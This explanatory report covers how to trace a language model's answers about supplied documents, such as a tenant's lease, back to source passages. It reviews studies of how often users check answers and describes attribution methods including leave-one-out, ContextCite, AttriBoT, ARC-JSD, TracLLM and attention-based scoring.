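# When to Trust a Language Model's Answer from Supplied Documents: Attribution as a Test for Reliance

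## What does it mean to trace a statement to its source?

In research on language models, attribution means linking a statement in a model's answer to the text it is based on. A language model is a program that writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using probabilities learned from a very large body of text. People use these models to answer questions about documents such as contracts, patient notes, and web search results. The documents are often too long for the person asking to read, and the answer may be wrong. A tool that points to the few passages behind each sentence would let a reader check the answer by reading only those passages.

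The context is the text that the model receives along with the question. A source is a part of the context, usually a sentence or a passage. A statement is a part of the answer that the reader wants to check, usually one sentence. Memory is what the model learned in training and can state without the context. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

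### How documents reach the model

A language model's training stops at some date, and it never covered a tenant's lease or a company's internal files. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), named by Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, fills this gap by fetching text when a question arrives. In the usual design, software cuts the documents into chunks beforehand, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers used to compare meanings. The same embedding model converts the question, and the system picks the chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's. The language model plays no part in that choice, as *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) notes, and only writes the answer with the chosen chunks in its context. Newer systems often use agents,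 models that decide as they go whether to search, what to search for and how often, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. The context then contains whatever the agent opened, and the person who asked may never have seen any of it.

Long-context use gives the model the whole document instead of selected passages. OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens. Anthropic, in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, announced a window of a million tokens and up to 600 images or PDF pages in one request. A 120-page lease at 500 words a page comes to roughly 80,000 tokens, so it fits easily in either window. But a model may not use everything that fits equally well. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) cites earlier findings that accuracy depends on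 where in the context a fact sits, and that the length a model can use well is far shorter than the advertised one. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, examined both long-context use and retrieval with thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They found that similarity search is far more reliable at finding one of the passages a question needs than at finding all of them. If a lease has a notice clause on one page and an amendment to it eighty pages later, the search could find one and miss the other.

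Neither route shows which passages a given sentence came from. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, points out that standard RAG does not by itself provide attribution. A list of retrieved passages records what the model received, but the model may have used little of it. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, the original RAG system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved document contained the answer. Its generator was BART-large, which is tiny by current standards at about 400 million parameters. Lewis and colleagues counted the result as an advantage, since a system that can only copy out passages would have scored zero on those questions. Some of the correct answers may have drawn on clues in the passages and others on the model's memory, but in both cases a reader looking for the answer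 in the retrieved text would not have found it.

### A lease and three sentences

Suppose a tenant uploads a 120-page lease and asks a language model how much notice to give before moving out. The model answers, "You must give 60 days' written notice. You can send the notice by email. You owe rent until the notice period ends."

Page 31 of the lease lets the tenant end the tenancy on 60 days' written notice. Page 58 lets the landlord send notices by email but requires the tenant to use registered post. Page 74 makes rent payable until the end of any notice period. So the first and third sentences of the answer match the lease and the second does not, but the tenant, who has not read the lease, sees all three stated with equal confidence.

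Page 31 could be "behind" the first sentence because it caused the model to write the sentence or because it backs the sentence up. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) found that two research communities were using the word "attribution" for these two different relations. In the paper's terms, contributive attribution identifies what caused the model to produce its output, and corroborative attribution identifies what backs the output up. We will call the two relations influence and support.

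A source influences a statement if removing or changing the source changes the probability that the model writes the statement. Let p(S | C) be the probability that the model writes statement S given the context C and the question. The source's influence is some measure of the difference between p(S | C) and the same probability with the source removed from C. For example, if the model gives "60 days' written notice" a probability of 0.9 with page 31 in the context and 0.05 without it, page 31 has a large influence. Worledge and colleagues first defined influence for training data, where the comparison is with a model trained without the document in question. In an appendix, they extend the definition to the context, where the comparison only requires running the model again without the source, a procedure called ablation.

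Language models assign probabilities to exact words, which complicates measures based on those probabilities. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a model that puts the moon's diameter at "3,475 kilometers". If removing a source made the model write "3,475,000 meters" instead, a measure based on probabilities could show a large change, while one based on meaning would show none.

A source supports a statement if a reader could conclude the statement from it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced this standard as "attributable to identified sources". A statement s meets it if an ordinary reader of a passage P would affirm "According to P, s". The statement must make sense on its own, so the evaluator first adds any missing context. For example, "You can send the notice by email" becomes "A tenant under this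 lease can send notice to end the tenancy by email", which page 58 contradicts. The source does not have to use the same words as the statement. A passage with George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the statement that he was 25 when it came out, although the passage never gives his age. How much arithmetic or background knowledge to allow is a matter of judgment, and Rashkin and colleagues list examples on which readers may differ.

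Support is a relation between two texts, so the same pages would support the same three sentences even if a different model had written them. Worledge and colleagues observe this of corroborative attribution in general. Influence also depends on the particular model. A tenant can therefore judge support by reading, but judging influence requires access to the model, or at least to a tool that has that access.

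The two relations can come apart in either direction. Assume that ablation gives the results in this table.

| Relation of source to statement | In the lease | What a reader might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Influence and support | Page 31, for "60 days' written notice" | The model took the statement from this passage and read it correctly. |
| Influence, no support | Page 58, for "by email" | The model probably misread the passage. |
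| Support, no measurable influence | Page 74, for "rent until the notice period ends" | The lease agrees, but the model drew on memory or on another passage. |
| Neither | A page on parking, for any of the three | This passage is irrelevant. If every passage is, nothing in the lease stands behind the statement. |

The inference in the second row needs some care, because a sentence may need more than one passage to support it. If page 31 gave only the 60 days and page 4 required every notice to be in writing, each page would influence the first sentence and neither would support all of it, even though nobody had misread anything. Rashkin and colleagues allow for this by applying their test to a set of passages together, and a reader checking attributed sources should do the same.

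### Is it true, does the lease support it, did the lease produce it?

Neither influence nor support settles whether a statement is true. Suppose the landlord and the tenant signed a letter last year cutting the notice period to 30 days, and the tenant forgot to upload it. "You must give 60 days' written notice" is then false, even though the lease fully supports it and page 31 led the model to write it. The email sentence misreads page 58, but it could still be true if local law lets tenants give notice by email whatever the lease requires. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of their framework, which takes the source as given, and they expect other methods to judge the source's quality.

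Worledge and colleagues describe a lawyer who uses a model to draft a rental contract. The lawyer could trace influence to see whether the draft borrows from contracts written for another state, and check support to see whether it complies with local law. The lawyer has reason to do both checks because a draft could pass either one and fail the other.

The published terminology makes support and influence easy to confuse. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which presents a tool for measuring influence by ablation, uses "context attribution" to mean finding the parts of the context that led to a statement. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term to mean finding the sentences that support an answer. "Faithfulness" is also ambiguous, since some authors use it to mean support and others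 use it to mean influence. Before comparing two attribution scores, it helps to check which relation each one measures.

Scoring methods can also fail to separate these questions. A benchmark that marks only the final answer gives full credit to a model that guessed correctly or answered from memory. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also require line numbers. In one of their tests, a model must identify which character in a long text cannot eat brandade, a fish dish, and return both the name, Stuart, and the line where Stuart mentions being vegan. This stricter test checks whether the answer is true and whether the line supports it, but a model can still return the correct line without having used it to find the name.

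### Citations and post-hoc attribution

Many assistants already print references next to their sentences. Here, a citation means a reference that the model itself writes into its answer. Post-hoc attribution instead starts from the finished statement and looks for its sources. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, between references produced in one pass with the answer and references added or verified after drafting. According to *C²-Cite* (2026), a single pass is efficient but relies on the model following the required format precisely, whereas post-hoc methods need a second round of computation but work on models that haven't been trained to cite.

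For a reader deciding what to believe, the more important difference is that a citation is itself model output. The model generates "(p. 58)" in the same way as the words before it, and the reference can be wrong in the same way. A correct citation can still mislead the reader about where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for Germany's capital. If the model has "Berlin" in memory, it can cite a document that happens to agree, and the printed answer is identical to one taken from the document. The paper calls this post-rationalization. It defines a citation as faithful only if the cited document was in the context, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it, which is the first row of the table above.

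Post-hoc attribution is not automatically better. Some post-hoc tools search for any text that supports the finished statement. Wallat and colleagues call such references unfaithful by design, because the search does not depend on how the model produced the answer. For the email sentence, such a tool might well return nothing, since nothing in the lease supports that sentence. A tool that measures influence should return page 58, which is the page the tenant needs to see. Most of the post-hoc tools that matter in this report therefore measure influence and leave the reader to judge whether the text supports the statement.

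### From attribution to reliance

Reliance means acting on a statement as if it were true. The tenant relies on the answer by emailing the landlord and booking a van for 60 days later. Overreliance means relying on a statement that is false. If the answer is wrong and the email does not count as notice, the tenant continues to owe rent. Never relying on the model's answers would avoid this mistake, but it would also make the model of little use.

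A gate is a rule that allows a statement to be relied on only if it passes a check, and otherwise flags it, sends it to a person or withholds it. The gate examined here uses attribution as the check. A tool finds the sources that most influenced the statement, the reader (or a second model) reads only those, and the statement passes only if they support it. This approach is based on Cohen-Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that a statement is less likely to be accurate when its attributed sources do not support it.

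In the lease example, the tool would return page 31 for the first sentence, the tenant would read one clause, and the sentence would pass. For the second, it would return page 58, where the tenant would see that only the landlord may use email, and the sentence would fail. The gate is meant to catch this kind of error, and here that takes a minute's reading in a 120-page document. For the third sentence, no source scores high enough to return, so the gate holds back a correct statement that page 74 fully supports. The tenant can then search the lease by hand or do without the answer. If the forgotten letter exists, the first sentence still passes, because the model drew it from page 31 and that page supports it.

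## What does it cost to check an answer by hand, and how often do people do it?

The gate saves the tenant the time it would take to read the whole lease. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words per minute. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, so a context of 100,000 tokens holds about 75,000 words. Reading it once at the average speed takes 315 minutes (75,000 ÷ 238), or five and a quarter hours. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words per minute, so most would take about four to seven hours.

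The lease has 60,000 words, so reading it would take the tenant a little over four hours. That is probably an underestimate, because contracts tend to use long words. Brysbaert found that people read fiction faster than non-fiction, at 260 words per minute, because its words are shorter. People also read more slowly in a second language.

If an attribution tool returns three sentences of 25 words each, the tenant can read them in 19 seconds. The tenant may need the surrounding text to understand them, but reading the full page around each sentence would still take only about six minutes. The tool saves less time as the answer gets longer, because one reading of the lease covers every statement, while the tool returns new sentences for each. At 75 words per statement, reading all 100,000 tokens would be faster only if the answer had more than 1,000 statements.

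Few people would read every word to answer one question, so the time for a full reading overstates how long a manual check would take. The psychologist Ronald Carver, whose estimates Brysbaert reviews, put skimming at 450 words per minute and scanning for particular words at 650. Scanning 75,000 words would still take nearly two hours. A computer search for "notice" is much faster, but it would return every clause about notices in the lease and miss any clause that uses a different word.

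The largest contexts are too long for a person to read in full to check an answer. A person would need about 48 hours to read the longest input GPT-6 Astra accepts, and more than 52 hours to read the longest Claude Opus 4.6 accepts.

### Errors become more common as the context grows

Models tend to make more mistakes with a long context, so supplying one does not reduce the need for checking. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 1 billion and 480 billion parameters. Roig filled a database with invented facts, used templates to generate documents from it, and asked questions that the database could answer, so no person or model had to grade the results. Some questions were about people or details that the documents never mentioned, so any specific answer to them was fabricated.

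The table compares the lowest fabrication rate Roig found at each length with the time a person would need to read that much text.

| Context length | Words | Time to read once | Lowest fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 24,000 | 1 h 41 min | 1.19% |
| 128,000 tokens | 96,000 | 6 h 43 min | Nearly three times as high |
| 200,000 tokens | 150,000 | 10 h 30 min | Above 10% |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 750,000 | 52 h 31 min | Not tested |

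Only 26 of the models could handle 128,000 tokens, and Roig tested only 11 at 200,000, so the last column does not show how any single model changed. But individual models also got worse. GLM 4.5's overall accuracy fell from about 97% at 32,000 tokens to 87% at 128,000, and Qwen3 Coder 480B's fell from about 90% at 32,000 to 71% at 200,000.

Fabrications of this kind are especially laborious to check by hand. If a model invents a pet deposit, no clause in the lease will contradict it, so the tenant has to read the whole document to be sure it doesn't mention one, or trust a word search.

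Newer models show a similar decline. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a limited set of outputs, and all three lost accuracy as the input grew. On LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, Jev scored 93.5% on examples of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% on examples of around 20,000, though the longer examples may also have been harder in other ways. A second test compared accuracy by the position of the supporting sentence in the context. All three models still did worst when it was near the middle, an effect that researchers described in 2023 as "lost in the middle". The clause that the model misread in the lease example, on page 58 of 120, would be in about the worst place, but this test used at most 16,000 tokens, a fifth of the length of the lease.

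Agents have the same difficulty. *LOCA-bench* (2026) varies how much information an agent must handle to complete a task. When the environment description was 8,000 tokens long, most models scored above 70%, and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 96%. Average accuracy dropped quickly as the description grew, though the strongest models were two to three times as accurate as the open-weight models in the longer settings.

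At least one test found almost no loss of accuracy from adding text. In *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B answered 98.5% of 200 questions correctly with no added text and 98% with 15,000 words of it. But 15,000 words is only about 20,000 tokens, and the model could already answer nearly all the questions without them. The test therefore measured whether the model could ignore irrelevant text, which is easier than finding a clause on page 58. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may lose less accuracy at the same lengths.

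### How often people check

Most assistants that search the web print references, so a user can start checking with a click. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) studied how good these references are and whether people use them. In July 2025 they put 30 questions to nine systems, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B, and collected 1,517 references. One author rated each reference from 1 to 4 on five criteria and settled the ratings with the other author. For accuracy, ChatGPT's references averaged 3.25, Claude's 3.23 and Gemini's 3.19. Qwen's averaged the lowest, at 2.27, and the other five systems fell in between. These ratings concern the quality of the source itself, with the lowest mark for references that did not exist, so a high rating does not mean that the source supports the sentence next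 to it.

Ouyang and Narechania then asked 12 undergraduates to use all nine systems, study the answers and judge their accuracy. The students received no instructions about references. Hover and click rates stayed below 25% on every platform. The rates were highest on ChatGPT, where students hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references such as Qwen.

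Twelve students are too few to establish a rate for the public, and they had nothing at stake if they were wrong about, say, why leaves change color. Mouse movements also don't show when a student reads a website's name and decides that it looks reliable. Still, the students were asked to judge accuracy, and they mostly did so without opening the sources. One reason may be the time it takes to read them. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If each led to a page of 1,000 words, reading them all would take about 40 minutes.

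Conversation logs cover far more people but record less of what they do. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied conversations up to October 2025 that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had shared publicly or agreed to release. In 28.7% of the 368,644 cases where a user replied to an answer containing a checkable claim or recommendation, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. A language model sorted the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with 89% of its "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels in a sample.

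The 28.7% is not comparable with the students' click rates. Biswas and Lin count asking "Are you sure?" as checking, even though the user is consulting the same system that may have made the mistake. They count a user who looks up the answer elsewhere and then continues the conversation as accepting it, because the logs do not record clicks or outside searches. The figure also leaves out answers that received no reply.

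In the same logs, users often seem to have had little to inspect. About 31.9% of the answers used phrases that appeal to research, experts or reports, while only 1.33% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because only about two thirds of the phrases in a small sample were actual appeals to authority. The second may be too low, because the exported logs may have lost some links that users saw on screen. After correcting for the false matches, appeals to authority were still about 16 times as common as web addresses.

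Scrutiny also varied widely between conversations. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most skeptical tenth checked or challenged answers more than 70% of the time. These conversations were more common in technical help than in writing tasks, perhaps partly because users soon find out when code fails but may not notice an error in a summary.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied why people check a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot running GPT-4.1. They controlled whether the answers were right, and three of the six were wrong. Web sources tend to mislead on these questions. One question was which non-primate animals first showed that they could recognize themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, but many pages credit a later and more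 famous study of Asian elephants. Participants could use any source they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted sources other than AI on all six questions and 63 did so on none. The chatbot's correctness had no measurable effect on whether participants looked elsewhere. Participants who trusted chatbots in general were less likely to consult other sources, and those who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to consult sources other than AI. The chatbot always supplied links, but these made up only about 1% of the non-AI pages participants opened, because participants who checked nearly always ran their own search.

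Participants who visited more non-AI pages did not answer more accurately, though those who tended to consult other AI tools did. The researchers picked questions with conflicting sources, so searching may help more with ordinary questions. Participants may also have checked more often than people do in daily life, because they knew that the extension was recording them and many people dropped out when asked to install it.

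### Time pressure among experts

Even professional researchers run short of time to check answers. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built PaperTrail, an interface that splits an answer into claims, matches them to evidence in the source papers, and marks those the papers do not support. In their experiment, 26 NASA scientists and engineers each edited two drafts of about 300 words that Google's Gemini had written from four papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and an interface with ordinary source citations for the other.

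The guideline was 20 minutes per draft. The four papers were 11 to 16 pages each, so at 500 words a page, reading all four in full would have taken roughly an hour and a half to two and a quarter hours. More than half of the participants mentioned time constraints. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Another had not read any of the papers and thought the AI's answers were "close enough to complete the task at hand".

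PaperTrail lowered participants' trust in the model but did not detectably change how much they relied on it. Average trust fell from 4.22 with ordinary citations to 3.68 with PaperTrail, on a seven-point scale. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the draft survived editing, where 1 means that the participant changed nothing. The scores were 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference that chance could easily explain.

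This measure can count careful checking as reliance. One participant questioned the model to verify its responses and then left the draft unchanged, which gives the same score as not checking at all. Participants also found PaperTrail slow and cluttered, so a tool meant to reduce the work of checking added some work of its own. The result shows that doubt alone may not lead people to edit, but it is weak evidence of what they would do with a faster tool and more time.

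### Is it unreasonable not to check?

People often have a better reason than laziness for not reading the whole document to check an answer. Checking makes sense only when the expected loss from an undetected error outweighs the time and effort of looking for it, and a full read often takes too long to be worthwhile. The lowest fabrication rate in Roig's study was 1.19%, at 32,000 tokens. At that rate, someone who read the whole document after every question, at an hour and 41 minutes each time, would spend about 140 hours for each fabrication caught. At 200,000 tokens, a 10% rate would still mean about 105 hours for each one, which few everyday questions justify.

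Many people say they weigh the consequences of a wrong answer when deciding whether to check it. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. Among those who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. A quarter said they decided according to what could go wrong. One participant explained, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%." That policy is sensible when little depends on the answer, and the same person reported checking when writing a university essay.

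These habits are self-reported, though, and people may overstate how carefully they check. Ryser and colleagues noticed that some participants who claimed to verify everything also admitted accepting the model's summaries uncritically. The researchers also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy.

The results of the experiment by Yazan and colleagues are harder to explain as careful weighing. Participants earned £12.50 an hour plus an accuracy reward of £0.10 per question. At that hourly rate, ten pence pays for 29 seconds, so skipping a search was defensible. But the stakes were the same for everyone, and 82 people searched every time. If people were mainly weighing effort against benefit, more of them would probably have checked some questions and skipped others. Instead, most had a fixed routine.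 Some of that could reflect differences in how much they valued being right or how quickly they could search. But prior trust in chatbots also predicted who searched, and that trust was no guide to which of the six answers were wrong.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues combine the two explanations. They suggest that people fall back on quick, intuitive judgments even when they know they should think harder, and that participants saw too little benefit in verifying to justify the effort. On this view, easier access to evidence should help, but only if people use it. The students' low click rates and the neglected links in the GPT-4.1 experiment are discouraging, but both sets of references led to web pages that the user would then have to search, rather than to the two or three sentences behind a particular statement.

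Checking only some answers can be reasonable if people choose them by how much harm a mistake would do, which they usually know. Checking only the answers that seem suspicious is riskier. One participant in Ryser and colleagues' study verified answers only when they seemed "wrong or unclear", but in the experiment people searched just as often after a right answer as after a wrong one. The tenant's three sentences are all short, clear and plausible, so someone who checked only the sentence that looked odd would have no reason to pick the one about email.

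## How do tools find the passages that led to a statement?

The simplest form of ablation is leave-one-out attribution, which removes one source at a time and reruns the model. In each run, the model processes the original answer rather than writing a new one, and computes the probability of each token in the statement given the remaining context and the earlier part of the answer. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole statement.

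A source's score is the fall in log-probability when it is missing:

score of source i = log p(S | C) − log p(S | C without source i)

Logarithms keep the numbers manageable, because the probability of any particular 20-word sentence is usually tiny. In the lease example, removing page 31 lowered the probability of "60 days' written notice" from 0.9 to 0.05, so page 31 scores ln(0.9 / 0.05), or about 2.9. A page on parking scores about 0. A negative score means the model is more likely to produce the statement without the source.

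The drawback is the amount of computation. As Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) note in *AttriBoT*, the method takes one run for each source plus one with the full context. The lease has about 2,400 sentences of 25 words, so scoring every sentence would take 2,401 runs of roughly 80,000 tokens each. But the same runs serve all three of the tenant's statements, since each run gives the probability of every token in the answer.

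Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of its neighbors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text saying that John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. Repetition can also hide a passage's effect. If the lease gives the notice period on two pages, removing just one of them may barely change the answer.

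### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tool, ContextCite, removes many sources at once and works out afterwards what each one contributed. It has four steps:

1. Keep or drop each source at random, with equal chances, and compute the probability p that the model would still write the statement.
2. Convert p to a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)).
3. Repeat this with new random selections, 32 times or more.
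4. Fit the equation logit = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … to the results, where vᵢ is 1 in the runs that included source i and 0 in the others.

The weight wᵢ is the attribution score of source i. The formula uses the logit because a sum of weights can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, 0.9 has a logit of about 2.2, and 0.1 has a logit of about −2.2.

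Suppose a context has three sources, and the model gives the statement a probability of 0.9 whenever the first source is present and 0.1 whenever it is absent, regardless of the other two. The logit is then 2.2 with the first source and −2.2 without it, so the fit gives that source a weight of 2.2 − (−2.2), or about 4.4, and gives the others zero. Leave-one-out would score the first source at ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. The two methods measure the same behavior on different scales, so a ContextCite score of 4 is not equivalent to a leave-one-out score of 4.

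The equation assumes that sources act independently, but sometimes they don't. Suppose page 31 gave only the 60-day period, page 4 required notice to be in writing, and the model gave "60 days' written notice" a probability of 0.9 with both pages present and 0.1 otherwise. The best fit gives each page a weight of about 2.2 but is no longer exact, because it predicts a probability of 0.75 with both pages present instead of 0.9. It still ranks the two pages above everything else in the lease, which is what the tenant needs.

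### Why 32 runs can be enough for 98 sentences

In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, ContextCite uses only 32 runs to attribute an answer about the weather in Antarctica to sentences in a 98-sentence context. Fitting an equation with 98 unknown weights would normally take at least 98 runs, but ContextCite can use fewer because most of the weights are close to zero. It fits the equation with LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights, so a source gets a nonzero weight only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

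If only one sentence matters, the probability of the statement is high in the roughly 16 runs that include that sentence and low in the rest. Each sentence is included at random, so the chance that any other given sentence appears in exactly the same runs is about one in four billion. The pattern of high and low probabilities therefore identifies the sentence that matters. The same principle applies when several sentences are influential and the probabilities are noisier, but the patterns are harder to separate.

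Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a theorem that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k log d, where d is the number of sources and k is the number that matter. If k stayed the same, going from 98 sentences to the 2,400 in the lease would raise the number of runs from 32 to about 54. To check that k is small, they removed single sentences from contexts given to Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and counted those whose removal at least doubled or halved the statement's probability. There were usually only a handful, even in long articles. A summary of the whole lease would probably depend on many more sentences than an answer about the notice period.

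Llama-3-8B, though, accepts at most 8,192 tokens, about a tenth of the lease, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues left out any example that did not fit, so their tests did not include very long contexts. Their main comparison used Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks. With 32 runs, ContextCite generally matched or beat the alternatives, including leave-one-out, and more runs improved it further.

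### How researchers score the scores

Comparisons like this need a standard for good attribution. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures. One, the top-k log-probability drop, removes the k highest-scoring sources together and records how far the log-probability of the statement falls. A bigger drop means the method found more influential sources. When k is 1, leave-one-out gets the best possible score, because it tries removing each source individually.

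The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all of the scores instead of only the highest. For each of a set of random removals, the sum of the remaining sources' scores is used to predict how likely the statement still is. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities, so it is 1 if the predictions rank the removals correctly and about 0 if they are no better than chance.

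In the three-source example, a method that gives all the credit to the first source has a top-1 drop of 2.2 and an LDS of 1, while one that gives it all to the second scores 0 on both. Users can apply the same test to their own documents by holding back a few runs from the fit and checking whether the scores predict them, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest. This would show whether to trust the attribution for that answer.

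Both measures test whether the context influenced a statement, not whether the statement is true. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes them as checks on whether the scores reflect what the context contributed to the original response. A method that returns page 58 for the email sentence does well on both measures, even though the sentence is wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues separately tested whether the returned sources help identify wrong answers.

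### Shortcuts for long contexts

AttriBoT computes the leave-one-out score more efficiently. A language model processes text from left to right, so its calculations for the first 57 pages of the lease are the same whether or not page 58 follows. AttriBoT stores and reuses those calculations, which saves about half the work without changing the scores.

A tool can also search in two stages. For the lease, it could remove each of the 120 pages in turn, keep the three with the highest scores, and then remove each of the roughly 60 sentences on those pages in turn. This takes about 180 runs instead of 2,401, and the last 60 process only three pages each. The approach relies on a page's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. Liu and colleagues checked this for paragraphs on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents, and found a correlation of 0.97.

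Finally, AttriBoT can use a smaller model from the same family to score an answer that a larger one wrote. Liu and colleagues found that scores from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters were highly correlated with those from a 70-billion-parameter model. When they used the small models to discard half of the sources, the remaining half contained 90% of the important ones. Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast in some cases, and 30 times as fast as writing the answer. The large models in these experiments were Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

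*Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents ARC-JSD, which also removes one sentence at a time but compares more of the model's output. At each position in the answer, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write, and leave-one-out considers only the token it wrote. Suppose that removing a sentence left the probability of "email" at 0.4 but shifted most of the rest from "registered post" to "text message". Leave-one-out would show no effect, but ARC-JSD would, because it measures how much the whole set of probabilities changes. It calculates the Jensen-Shannon divergence at each token, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and at most ln 2, and adds up the results over the answer.

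Li and colleagues tested ARC-JSD on Qwen2 and Gemma2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. On MuSiQue, a benchmark whose contexts average 94 sentences, it improved accuracy by about 10.7% on average over the methods they compared it with. A result counts as accurate if the top-ranked sentence is one the benchmark labels as necessary for the answer. Because the labels identify sentences that support the answer, a method could be marked wrong for correctly identifying a sentence that misled the model.

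The paper's compute comparison also favors ARC-JSD too much. On MuSiQue, its formula gives ContextCite with 256 runs about seven times the compute of ARC-JSD, but it treats each run as if it processed 256 sentences. The contexts average 94 sentences, and ContextCite drops about half of them in each run. Based on the number of sentences actually processed, ContextCite uses about 1.4 times as much compute as ARC-JSD with 256 runs, and much less with 32.

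*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under one assumption, the number of runs does not have to grow with the context. Its algorithm computes how the output responds to slightly reducing the model's attention to random combinations of sources, then uses the results to estimate what would happen if the model ignored any single source. Where an estimate may be too uncertain, the algorithm removes the source and measures the effect directly.

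To estimate every leave-one-out value to within an error proportional to ε, the algorithm needs on the order of √(log(1/ε)) / ε runs. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes about 14 times as many runs, whatever the document's length. Each run takes more computation than an ordinary one because it also computes derivatives. These figures hold if the model is stable, which roughly means that the complicated joint effects of turning many dials together are small. Liaw and colleagues found signs of this stability in Llama-3.2-1B on a small retrieval task. Nobody yet knows whether it holds for models hundreds of times larger.

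### Searching for passages that work together

Some statements depend on a combination of passages. If one passage says that Alice is taller than Bob and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone leads the model to write that Alice is taller than Charlie. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) use this example in *TracLLM* to explain why they score passages in combination with others.

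TracLLM looks for a fixed number of passages, five by default. For the lease, which contains 600 passages of 100 words, it would start with eight groups of 75. It would score each group, keep the best five, split each in half to make ten groups, and keep the best five again. After eight rounds, each group would be a single passage.

The main scoring method is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a payoff fairly among players. TracLLM adds the groups to an empty context one by one, in random order, and records how much each addition raises the probability of the statement. It repeats this with other orders. In the example above, a passage gets a large increase only when it is added after the other. A plain average would dilute these large increases, so TracLLM averages only the top 20% for each group. It also scores each group with two simpler methods and keeps the highest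 of the three scores.

With 20 random orders and up to ten groups, each round takes up to 200 runs, so the whole lease could take nearly 1,600. Computing Shapley values for all 600 passages separately would take 12,000 runs. TracLLM is faster than the method it improves on but slower than most of the others.

### Using the model's attention

Several methods avoid most of these runs by using attention weights, which the model computes anyway. For each token a language model processes, components called attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens, which set how much each head draws on them. A model may have a thousand or more heads. If the heads give page 58 a lot of weight when the model processes the words "by email", that page may have influenced those words.

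Averaging the attention weights of all the heads is unreliable. In the ContextCite experiments, the average worked almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. One reason is that heads can concentrate on different words. In an example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), Phi-3.5-mini was asked about the shortest field goal in a football game. One head concentrated on the three field-goal distances in the article, while two others concentrated on seemingly unrelated words.

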